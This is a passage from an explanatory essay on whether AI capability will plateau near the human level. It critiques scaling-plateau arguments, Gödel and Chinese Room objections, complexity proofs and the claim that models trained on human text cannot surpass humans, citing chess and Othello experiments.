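The diminishing returns in Lohn's figures also come partly from the choice of test. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so a model that already solves three quarters of the problems can gain at most 25 percentage points. Suppose a much harder set of problems followed the same kind of law, with each tenfold increase in compute cutting the average negative log pass rate by a quarter, roughly as in Lohn's projection. A model that solved 1% of them would reach about 3% after one tenfold increase, then 7%, 14% and 23% after the next three. The gains grow at each step because the model is still on the lower part of the S-shaped curve.

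This problem is more serious in Shukla's *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Shukla plotted accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute and drew an S-shaped curve anchored to two models. The curve levels off near 95%. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at $10^{25}$ FLOP, 3 at $10^{26}$ and less than 1 beyond $10^{27}$. Shukla concludes from this that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

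Shukla's conclusion doesn't follow, because an S-shaped curve always levels off, and so does any score with a maximum of 100%, however capable the models become. Shukla also uses 0.34, a figure from Hoffmann and colleagues, as the exponent for compute, but in their equation that is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is less than half as large.

The biggest problem is that Shukla treats 90% on this test as a stand-in for AGI. The curve reaches 90% at about $10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. If 90% amounted to AGI, scaling would already have reached it or come very close. Otherwise, a flat curve above 90% shows that the test has few questions left that the models get wrong, and doesn't measure how far away AGI is.

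Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a better argument on their site AI Snake Oil in 2024. They wrote that scaling laws measure only how well a model predicts the next word. Users care about new abilities, and no empirical law guarantees that these will keep appearing. A trend line also can't show when the trend is about to end. The speed of computer processors and of airliners each rose for decades and then stopped, largely because going faster was no longer worth the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

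Their premises are mostly sound, and the research on downstream tasks supports them. Arguing from a smooth loss curve straight to superhuman AI skips a step. But if the appearance of new abilities follows no known law, we don't know how far scaling goes. That is equally a reason to distrust confident predictions of success and estimates that put its probability close to zero. The processor example shows a limit on clock speed rather than on computing, since total performance kept rising as manufacturers put several cores on a chip.

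They also lean toward the view that language models can't do much beyond the tasks represented in their training data, and this more tentative premise could justify their stronger conclusion. If it is true, more text would stop adding new abilities once the training data covered every task that text will ever contain, even though the loss could keep falling. The premise is about how models generalize, so a scaling law for loss can neither confirm nor refute it.

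## The argument that intelligence is special to human minds

The doubts about scaling laws concern how language models generalize. An older argument, if it worked, would stop every kind of machine, however people trained it:

1. Human intelligence depends on something that machines lack.
2. General ability requires that thing.
3. So machines will stop at or below the human level.

Most of the best-known defenders of the first premise don't defend the second. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) argued on mathematical grounds that a mind can't be a machine, but allowed that machines might outdo minds in nearly every respect. The philosopher John Searle argued that computers understand nothing, using the example of a program that converses perfectly. The philosopher Dreyfus (1965) defended both premises in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, at least for digital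 computers. Two other arguments don't rely on the first premise. One is that learning human-like thinking from data takes an impossible amount of computation, and the other is that intelligence isn't a quantity, so nothing can have more of it than people do.

None of these arguments gives a reason to expect a limit near GPT-4 in particular, since GPT-4 was far below human level at most longer tasks.

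### Consciousness and performance

Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He also replied to nine objections. One was the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson's claim that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing imagined an examiner asking such a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The machine explains that "spring" wouldn't scan, and that a winter's day would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if the answers stayed that good, anyone who still denied that the machine was thinking would have equal reason to deny it of other people, whose feelings we can't observe directly either.

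A machine's answers are equally good whether or not it feels anything. Perhaps it feels nothing, and perhaps we credit other people with feelings because their bodies and brains resemble ours. But a claim about consciousness limits what machines can do only if some tasks can't be done well without consciousness, and anyone who argues this has to name those tasks.

Turing listed things that people said machines would never do, such as having a sense of humor, learning from experience, using words properly, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He noticed that people seldom gave reasons, and suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which had one narrow purpose and almost no memory. Anyone can test whether a machine uses words properly, but it is much harder to test whether it enjoys strawberries, and a machine that doesn't enjoy them might still beat every expert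 at every task.

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out everything that followed from their instructions. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work hadn't grown from what they had been taught.

Turing called the objection from telepathy "quite a strong one." He believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and suggested that a fair test might need a telepathy-proof room. The evidence has not held up, but the objection was better than most because it identified a specific ability that people would have and machines wouldn't, so an experiment could settle it.

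### The Gödel argument

Lucas also identified a specific, if peculiar, ability. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. For a system $S$, he constructed a statement $G$ that amounts to "$G$ cannot be proved in $S$". If $S$ proved $G$, it would contradict itself. So a consistent $S$ can't prove $G$, and since that is what $G$ states, $G$ is true.

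Lucas built on this as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so it corresponds to some formal system $S$.
2. If $S$ is consistent, the machine can't produce $G$.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that $G$ is true.
4. So the person is not that machine, and the same reasoning works against any other machine that someone proposes.

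Adding $G$ to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new unprovable statement. Lucas argued that the same is true even of a machine with a rule for adding such statements forever.

The problem is in step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, following an objection by Hilary Putnam, explains that a person can see that $G$ is true *if* $S$ is consistent, but a machine can prove that conditional too. To know that $G$ is true, the person must also know that $S$ is consistent, and people are not reliable judges of this. In 1932 Alonzo Church, a founder of the theory of computation, suggested to Gödel that the theorem wouldn't apply to Church's own logical system. Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser later proved that system inconsistent.

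Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes this exchange and two further objections. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a person might be a machine so complicated that no one could write its $G$ down. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, so he is limited in much the same way as the machine.

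The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. The second, *Shadows of the Mind*, has a more careful conclusion, discussed in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), that mathematicians don't find truths by a method they could know to be sound. They might still use a method whose soundness they can't know, which is close to Benacerraf's view. Penrose also proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes and might require new physics. Gödel was more cautious. He concluded that either the mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that nobody could ever solve. He believed the first, but accepted that his theorem didn't prove it. Most philosophers and logicians remain unconvinced by Lucas and Penrose, although, as *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*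 (2019) notes, they disagree about where the error lies.

Even if the argument worked, very little would follow about what AI can achieve. Turing remarked that a person can only beat one machine at a time, and that another machine may be cleverer. Lucas answered that the issue was whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and he called the question that the machine cannot answer correctly "rather niggling". If the theorem gave people a practical advantage, it would probably show up in mathematics, yet Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

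### Understanding and the body

In an argument Searle published in 1980, a person who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person uses the rulebook to work out which symbols to pass back, and these are good answers, but the person still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program with the same rules has nothing that the person lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

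A common reply is that the person is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook and do everything mentally, and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. The philosopher David Cole pointed out that if someone asks the room in Chinese what it had for breakfast, the answer won't be about Searle's breakfast. So if the program creates any understanding, it may belong to a mind other than Searle's, in which case his failure to understand would prove nothing about that mind.

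Philosophers have argued about Searle's Chinese Room for more than four decades, but the outcome doesn't affect how capable machines can become, because the thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands. He did not object to using computers to simulate mental abilities.

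Searle later drew a conclusion about what machines would do. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes him dismissing the danger of superintelligent computers killing people because they have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". That conclusion doesn't follow. A chess program can win games without having intelligence in Searle's sense. Similarly, a room that could discuss any subject in Chinese without understanding the language could presumably give good military advice.

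Dreyfus made claims about performance, so evidence could count against them. In a report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that digital computers couldn't reproduce three human ways of processing information. People are vaguely aware of things at the edge of their attention, so a chess player can sense that part of the board is promising without examining every piece. They also tell the essential from the inessential and tolerate ambiguity. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that programs could handle the two that don't depend on these abilities. He thought significant progress on the other two would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only known example.

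Dreyfus cited the weakness of chess programs as evidence, but a program named MacHack later beat him, as a review of his book in The New York Review of Books pointed out. Optimists were wrong about chess too. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* recalls Herbert Simon's prediction that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, which was 30 years too early. Dreyfus was largely right about the method he was criizing, which tried to write out intelligence as explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Researchers made much more progress with neural networks, which learn from examples. But he mistook the limits of that rule-based method for limits of digital computers. Neural networks also run on digital computers, and LLMs can interpret ambiguous pronouns without being given a rule for each one.

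Turing had explained the mistake in 1950. A rule of conduct is one a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light. A law of behavior is a law of nature about the person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation, but it doesn't follow that no laws of behavior govern what people do. An LLM, for example, has no rulebook for what it should write, but exact arithmetic determines the probability it gives each possible next token.

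Some critics hold that understanding requires a body, because people learn what a hamburger is by seeing and eating one. If they are right, the solution is to give computers cameras and arms, so the argument rules out only machines without bodies and doesn't make intelligence special to humans. Turing doubted that bodies mattered much, and cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, as proof that education needs only two-way communication. But Keller could still touch, taste and move around, which weakens the example. Arguments about LLMs, such as those of the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Tom Zahavy, also leave open the possibility that other machines could have what LLMs lack.

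### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five coauthors claimed to have proved that no practical method can create human-like AI by learning from data. They argued that the problem is intractable, meaning that the computation needed to solve it grows so fast with the problem's size that no realistic computer could keep up. Their argument doesn't depend on any special ingredient in the mind.

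Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the theorem and disputes what it shows. The problem, named AI-by-Learning, begins with a source of examples, each a situation $s$ paired with something a person did in it. The learner has to find a program $A$, no longer than a given length, such that

$$\Pr[A(s)\in B_s] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

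Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviors, $B_s$ is the set of behaviors that would be human-like in situation $s$, and $n$ is the size of the situation. The fraction is the score for choosing a behavior at random. The program has to beat that score by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations get larger, though not too quickly. This is a very weak requirement, and if even meeting it were intractable, human-level AI would look hopeless.

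The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. Here the hard problem is to tell, given a source of strings labeled 0 or 1, whether some short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. This problem is intractable under standard assumptions. But a fast, general learner would make it easy, because one could train the learner on the strings and check whether it beat chance. So under those assumptions, no such learner exists.

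The proof therefore requires a learner that works on any source of examples a computer could efficiently generate. Human behavior is one particular, highly structured source. The proof doesn't rule out a learner that succeeds on human behavior but fails on the artificial strings.

Guerzhoy argues that something must be wrong with the proof. If "human-like AI" is replaced with "classifying the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, the mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that task to be intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable. No learning method works well on every possible source of data, but a network's design can suit it to one kind, as the 2012 network's design suited it to images.

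One might repair the proof by finding some part of human behavior that is provably unlearnable. For instance, people can follow algorithms that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work out the method from examples. But people usually need pen and paper for this, and learning gets easier if the examples include the written steps. If the examples leave the steps out, the task may no longer be interesting. An AI's failure to predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, for example, would not be informative about AI, because nobody can predict it.

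Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable, and the structure of human behavior might still be too hard to learn. Experience with LLMs suggests otherwise, because they predict writing, one kind of human behavior, far better than chance. This makes the theorem a poor guide to how hard human data is to learn, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows with size.

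### Whether intelligence is a quantity

The writer Mike Brock (2026) makes a different objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. He draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller amounts added together. Length qualifies, because two one-meter rods end to end measure two meters. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like this. An IQ score records how far a person is from the average of a reference group, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

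The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related argument in a debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He argued that general intelligence is a statistical summary of how people's test scores vary together, like an overall score in the pentathlon. In his view, extending this concept to "superintelligence" is like inferring from faster athletes that there could be a Superman. He also argued that if superintelligence meant very high scores on parts of an IQ test, computers would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

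This is a good objection to some forecasts. Brock quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Altman's formula requires a scale on which equal steps are equal increases in intelligence, and no one has established such a scale.

But AI can surpass people even if intelligence isn't a quantity. Diamond scratches every other mineral on the Mohs scale, which shows that it is harder without measuring how much harder. An athlete who wins all five events of a pentathlon is the best overall under any sensible scoring system. Similarly, calling a general AI superhuman requires only comparing it with the best experts on each task. If the objection is that capability can't be higher or lower at all, it would also undermine the plateau claim, because it would then make little sense to say that general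 capability levels off.

Pinker also doubted that anyone could physically build a superintelligence. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson asked him to imagine something as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. Human evolution gives little reason to think this is impossible.

### Why the human level is an unlikely place to stop

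As Aaronson pointed out, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a person has to carry the brain around and feed it. Evolution also didn't select for ability in advanced mathematics, because it didn't help people survive. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. Its fastest nerve fibers carry signals at roughly 120 meters per second, while signals in cables travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Turing estimated in 1950 that the computer parts analogous to nerve cells were already about a thousand times faster. A data center can be much larger than a brain and draw millions of times as much power.

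These facts make it unlikely that the brain is as intelligent as any physical system can be, though they don't show how to build something more intelligent.

Genewein and colleagues list advantages that digital systems have over people, and that grow as computers improve. An LLM can read several books in seconds and hold far more in working memory than a person can. It can think faster on better hardware, or follow many lines of thought in parallel. A human expert takes decades to train, and the expertise is lost when the person dies, but anyone with a trained model's files can copy it exactly. So a system that thought only as well as a person would still be ahead in speed and memory.

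Digital machines may also have disadvantages. The brain is more like analog hardware than like a digital chip, and analog hardware could in principle use less energy. Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people form deep abstractions partly because they take in and communicate information so slowly. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may not need such abstractions, and so may never learn them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to transfer at least some human abstractions, but they leave open whether it transfers enough.

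AI has already gone from below human level to above it in several games. Chess programs began to beat strong players in the late 1980s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Progress continued after that, although it might have seemed to stall when three matches between leading players and computers in 2002 and 2003 ended in draws. In 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, and later programs could beat any human player while running on a phone.

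Progress in Go was faster. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee 100 games to none.

Chess and Go programs would probably have stalled near the level of human champions if human play were close to perfect, or if playing well required something only people have. Instead, they surpassed the champions. However, a program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won each game. Most professional work offers neither advantage. So chess and Go refute the idea that the human level is a general barrier, but they don't show that AI will pass it in law or management.

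### Universal intelligence

Some theorists have tried to define the upper end of the scale. The measure devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter scores an agent (anything that observes and acts) by its average performance across all tasks that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment that gives rewards, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

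AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives the simpler ones higher probability. As observations come in, it drops the hypotheses that don't fit and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. If it has seen only ones, it keeps both "always ones" and "a thousand ones and then zeros", and gives the first more weight. Then it takes the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining hypotheses, counting both immediate and future rewards. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none has a higher weighted average across all of them.

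No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program, and no general method can identify all the programs that never finish. Genewein and colleagues explain that computable approximations exist and keep improving with more computing power, but the simplest of them need rapidly growing amounts of it for each further gain.

The theory supports the view that the human level is an arbitrary point, since nothing in the definition singles it out. But we can infer little about what people can build from an upper bound that can't be reached. The speed of light is far above a sprinter's speed, but an engineer can't use it to work out how fast a car can go. The measure also depends on a choice of weights, so it doesn't answer Brock's doubt that intelligence is a natural quantity. If Penrose is right that brains use physics no computer can simulate, the environments AIXI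 considers don't include any world with people in it.

Genewein and colleagues see a possible connection between AIXI and LLMs. Training a very large network to predict varied data can approximate the predictive half of AIXI, and planning and search might supply the rest. They think this gives some support to the idea that the current approach could go well past the human level, but call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

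### Limits on any intelligence

Some physical limits apply to every intelligent system. Signals can't travel faster than light. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. A finite region with finite energy can hold only so much information. These limits are far beyond what brains or present-day chips achieve, so they would stop AI eventually, but not near the human level.

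Mathematics also limits AI, though less than one might expect. Gödel's theorem applies to advanced AI as it does to any other machine. Finding proofs is provably hard in general, but *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that this result is about a problem with infinitely many cases. It doesn't show that any particular theorem is out of reach. Guerzhoy criticized the proof about human-like AI for a similar reason, since a problem can be intractable in general even when the cases people care about are easy.

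Missing information is a more practical obstacle. Measurements have finite precision, and in a system like the weather, small errors grow until forecasts become useless. A more intelligent mind could use the data better, but it couldn't recover information that nobody measured.

Time may be the most important limit in practice. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments on living things, economies and societies run at the speed of those systems unless someone can simulate the systems accurately enough. They add that the known limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure aging. A superhuman AI might design a better cancer drug in an afternoon, but a trial measuring five-year survival would still take five years.

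## The argument that a model trained on human text cannot surpass humans

Pretraining rewards a language model for matching text that people wrote, so it can seem obvious that the model will never be more capable than those people. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post from 2026, rejects this argument but describes it as a common one. It goes as follows:

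1. Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce human writing.
2. A perfect reproduction of human writing is only as able as the people who wrote it.
3. So pretraining can't take a model above the human level.

Like the arguments that intelligence is special to human minds, this argument gives no reason to expect a plateau near GPT-4 in particular. If correct, it would mainly count against the narrow reading of the scaling-alone claim, that more pretraining is enough for superhuman AI.

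Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best case that training on human text imposes a ceiling. David Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson". They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently, but think that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". New theorems and technologies lie outside human data because nobody has thought of them yet. Imitation also copies mistakes. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by running experiments, which a model can't do by reading. Silver and Sutton see a similar ceiling in RLHF. If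 a person scores an answer by how good it looks rather than by what happens when someone acts on it, the model can't learn strategies that the person underrates.

The second premise also has a mathematical version, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove. Suppose $k$ experts are equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect imitator $\bar f$ gives each answer exactly as often as the group does, so its expected score $R$ is the group's average:

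$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i).$$

On these assumptions a perfect imitator is only as good as the average expert, which is an even lower ceiling than the premise claims.

### Predicting text and writing it

The first premise is flawed because predicting a text is a different task from writing one, and can be much harder. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list only had to pick pairs of primes and multiply them. To predict the primes, a model would have to factor each number, and a lot of encryption depends on how hard that is for large numbers.

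Ordinary writing has the same asymmetry. A scientific paper describes an experiment and then reports the result. The scientists didn't have to predict that result, because they ran the experiment, but a model given only the methods section does. Anything that improves the prediction lowers the loss, including an understanding of chemistry that no chemist has. Yudkowsky also points out that people may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict immediately, and that predicting someone's errors is different from being prone to them. A teacher who knows that a pupil always forgets to carry the one can predict the pupil's wrong answer and still add correctly.

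Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. Commenters on the post questioned how much this shows. One said that practically every task has room above the human level, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. Another accepted the broad conclusion but pointed out that the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers. His examples show that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but not that training will find that improvement.

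Language models passed people early at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and showed them the right token after each guess. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, all scored between 26% and 32%.

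Language models learn to give probabilities for every token, not just a best guess, so the researchers devised a second game. This time 54 people saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by the smallest GPT-2 model, and estimated how likely each was to be real. The researchers used 1,640 of these comparisons to estimate the players' loss, which was higher than GPT-2's.

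Both games put people at some disadvantage. Tokens are an unnatural unit for people, and the gap in the first game shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. In the second game, players could choose from only 11 probabilities, and people are bad at expressing confidence as a number. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning.

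Models can predict human text better than people can, but this alone does not make them better writers. GPT-2 was much worse at writing coherent text than the people it was compared with. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them, including details that don't affect the quality of the text.

### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

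A model that predicts perfectly will still make a novice's mistakes when it continues a novice's text. The second premise and the formula above seem to apply here, but the formula assumes the model gives each answer as often as people do, and nobody has to use the model that way.

When a model generates text, a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly it favors likely tokens. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales:

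$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{z}p(z)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as the model learned them. Near 0 the model almost always picks the likeliest option.

Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move, and 10% choose each of six bad moves. At temperature 1, a model that imitates the players perfectly also plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 73%, and near 0 it plays the best move almost every time. Sampling at low temperature works like a vote among the players, in which the best move gets the most votes even though most players missed it.

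The vote works because the errors are independent. If three people are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is $0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4\approx0.65$. With 101 people, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if 60% of players miss the best move and all choose the same wrong one, the wrong move wins the vote. The low-temperature model then plays it every time and does worse than the players it learned from.

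Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the chess website Lichess, by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data gave each game as a string of characters recording the moves and the result, with no board, rules or ratings. The models then played the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which they failed five times to produce a legal move.

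At the lowest temperature, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player at that level would expect to score over 90% against someone rated 1000. At temperature 1, neither model beat the best players in its training data. Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders, and different players blunder in different places.

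The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random mistakes largely explain why a 1000 player is weaker than a 1500 player, but not why a 1500 player is weaker than a 2000 player. If so, 1500 players tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove. Moves in higher-rated players' games also varied less, which fits this explanation. But the researchers could measure the variety only in positions that came up often, mostly in the opening and endgame, so their explanation is plausible but not proven.

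A rating of 1500 is also far below the best human play. The experiment refutes the second premise as a general rule, because these models surpassed everyone they learned from. It doesn't show that a model trained the same way on grandmasters' games would beat the world champion. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond every human expert.

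### Combining what different people know

Besides voting, a group can outdo its members by sending each question to whoever knows the answer, or by combining facts that different members hold. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested all three methods in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have seen them before. Simulated experts, who each knew part of the network, then wrote paragraphs for a model to train on.

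In the test of voting, each of 100 experts had 20% of the facts right and made random errors about the rest, and the model got over 80% right. In the test of sending questions to the right person, the experts had specialties. The model was almost perfect as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the network. This second method works even if everyone else shares a misconception about the subject, because the people who know it write more about it. It is also the most familiar way LLMs already exceed any one person, since no one can answer questions about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky as well as a chatbot can.

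Combining facts from different experts was harder. If one expert knows who employs a person and another knows which country that employer is in, neither can link the person to the country. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method that guesses the most common answer of the right type. Early tests suggested that a larger model would help little, but the model answered over 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step.

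People have made discoveries by combining published findings. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers. The two groups of researchers hardly read each other's work. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported the idea. A model trained on both literatures has all the material for such an inference, though it still has to make the connection.

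### A model of what the text is about

Making connections of this kind presumably requires a model to represent the things that text describes, and not only which words tend to follow which. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for such representations in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes color. The model received only lists of moves from 20 million games, with each move given as one of 60 tokens and no indication that the tokens stood for squares on a board.

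After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained small networks, called probes, to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the model was untrained. To check that the model used this information, the researchers altered its activity until the probe reported a different disc on one square. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a simpler encoding in the same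 model, which marks each disc as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, rather than as black or white.

The training games consisted of random legal moves, so the model had no expert to copy. It learned the process that produced the text, although the text never described that process. It didn't learn to play well, because its training didn't reward good moves.

But accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate internal model. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, contrasts the Othello result with a later study of transformers that predicted driving directions in New York City almost flawlessly, even though their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical and physically impossible routes.

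### Shared errors and missing facts

Part of the argument still holds. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, a majority vote will not correct it. Everything written by 1600 included Copernicus, but most astronomers still put the Earth at the center, and a model trained on that text would most likely have done the same. The text also included tables of planetary positions, which a model might have predicted better by putting the sun at the center. So a model could in principle have learned from the recorded observations something that most of the authors got wrong. Even then, it would probably have given the standard answer to a direct question, because that was what people wrote.

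Models trained only on old text may eventually show how serious this problem is. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on nothing written after 1930, and measure how surprising later news events are to it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models on text from before and after their cutoff dates. Loss on the later text was 30% higher for the 1913 model and 19% to 42% higher across all the historical models, but it was also 42% higher for a modern model with a 2023 cutoff. Later text differs in style and vocabulary as well as in facts, so these figures don't isolate what the older authors failed to understand. A better test would be to give a model trained on old text the measurements that physicists had in 1905 and see whether it could arrive at relativity.

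Text also can't supply a fact that nobody recorded, unless something on record implies it. This limits some discoveries more than others. A theorem follows from axioms that are already in print, so a model could reach it by reasoning. The side effects of a new drug depend on facts about the body that may not be in any text, so somebody has to run the trial. Silver and Sutton don't make this distinction when they place theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs beyond the reach of human data.

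Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs a startup, makes a broader objection. He told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net. In his view, more data and parameters make the mesh finer, but some holes always remain because a trained model can only recombine what it has stored. That may be true, but recombination can still lead to discoveries. Swanson's idea about fish oil was a recombination, and so is any proof that applies known rules to known axioms.

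### How training data limits discovery

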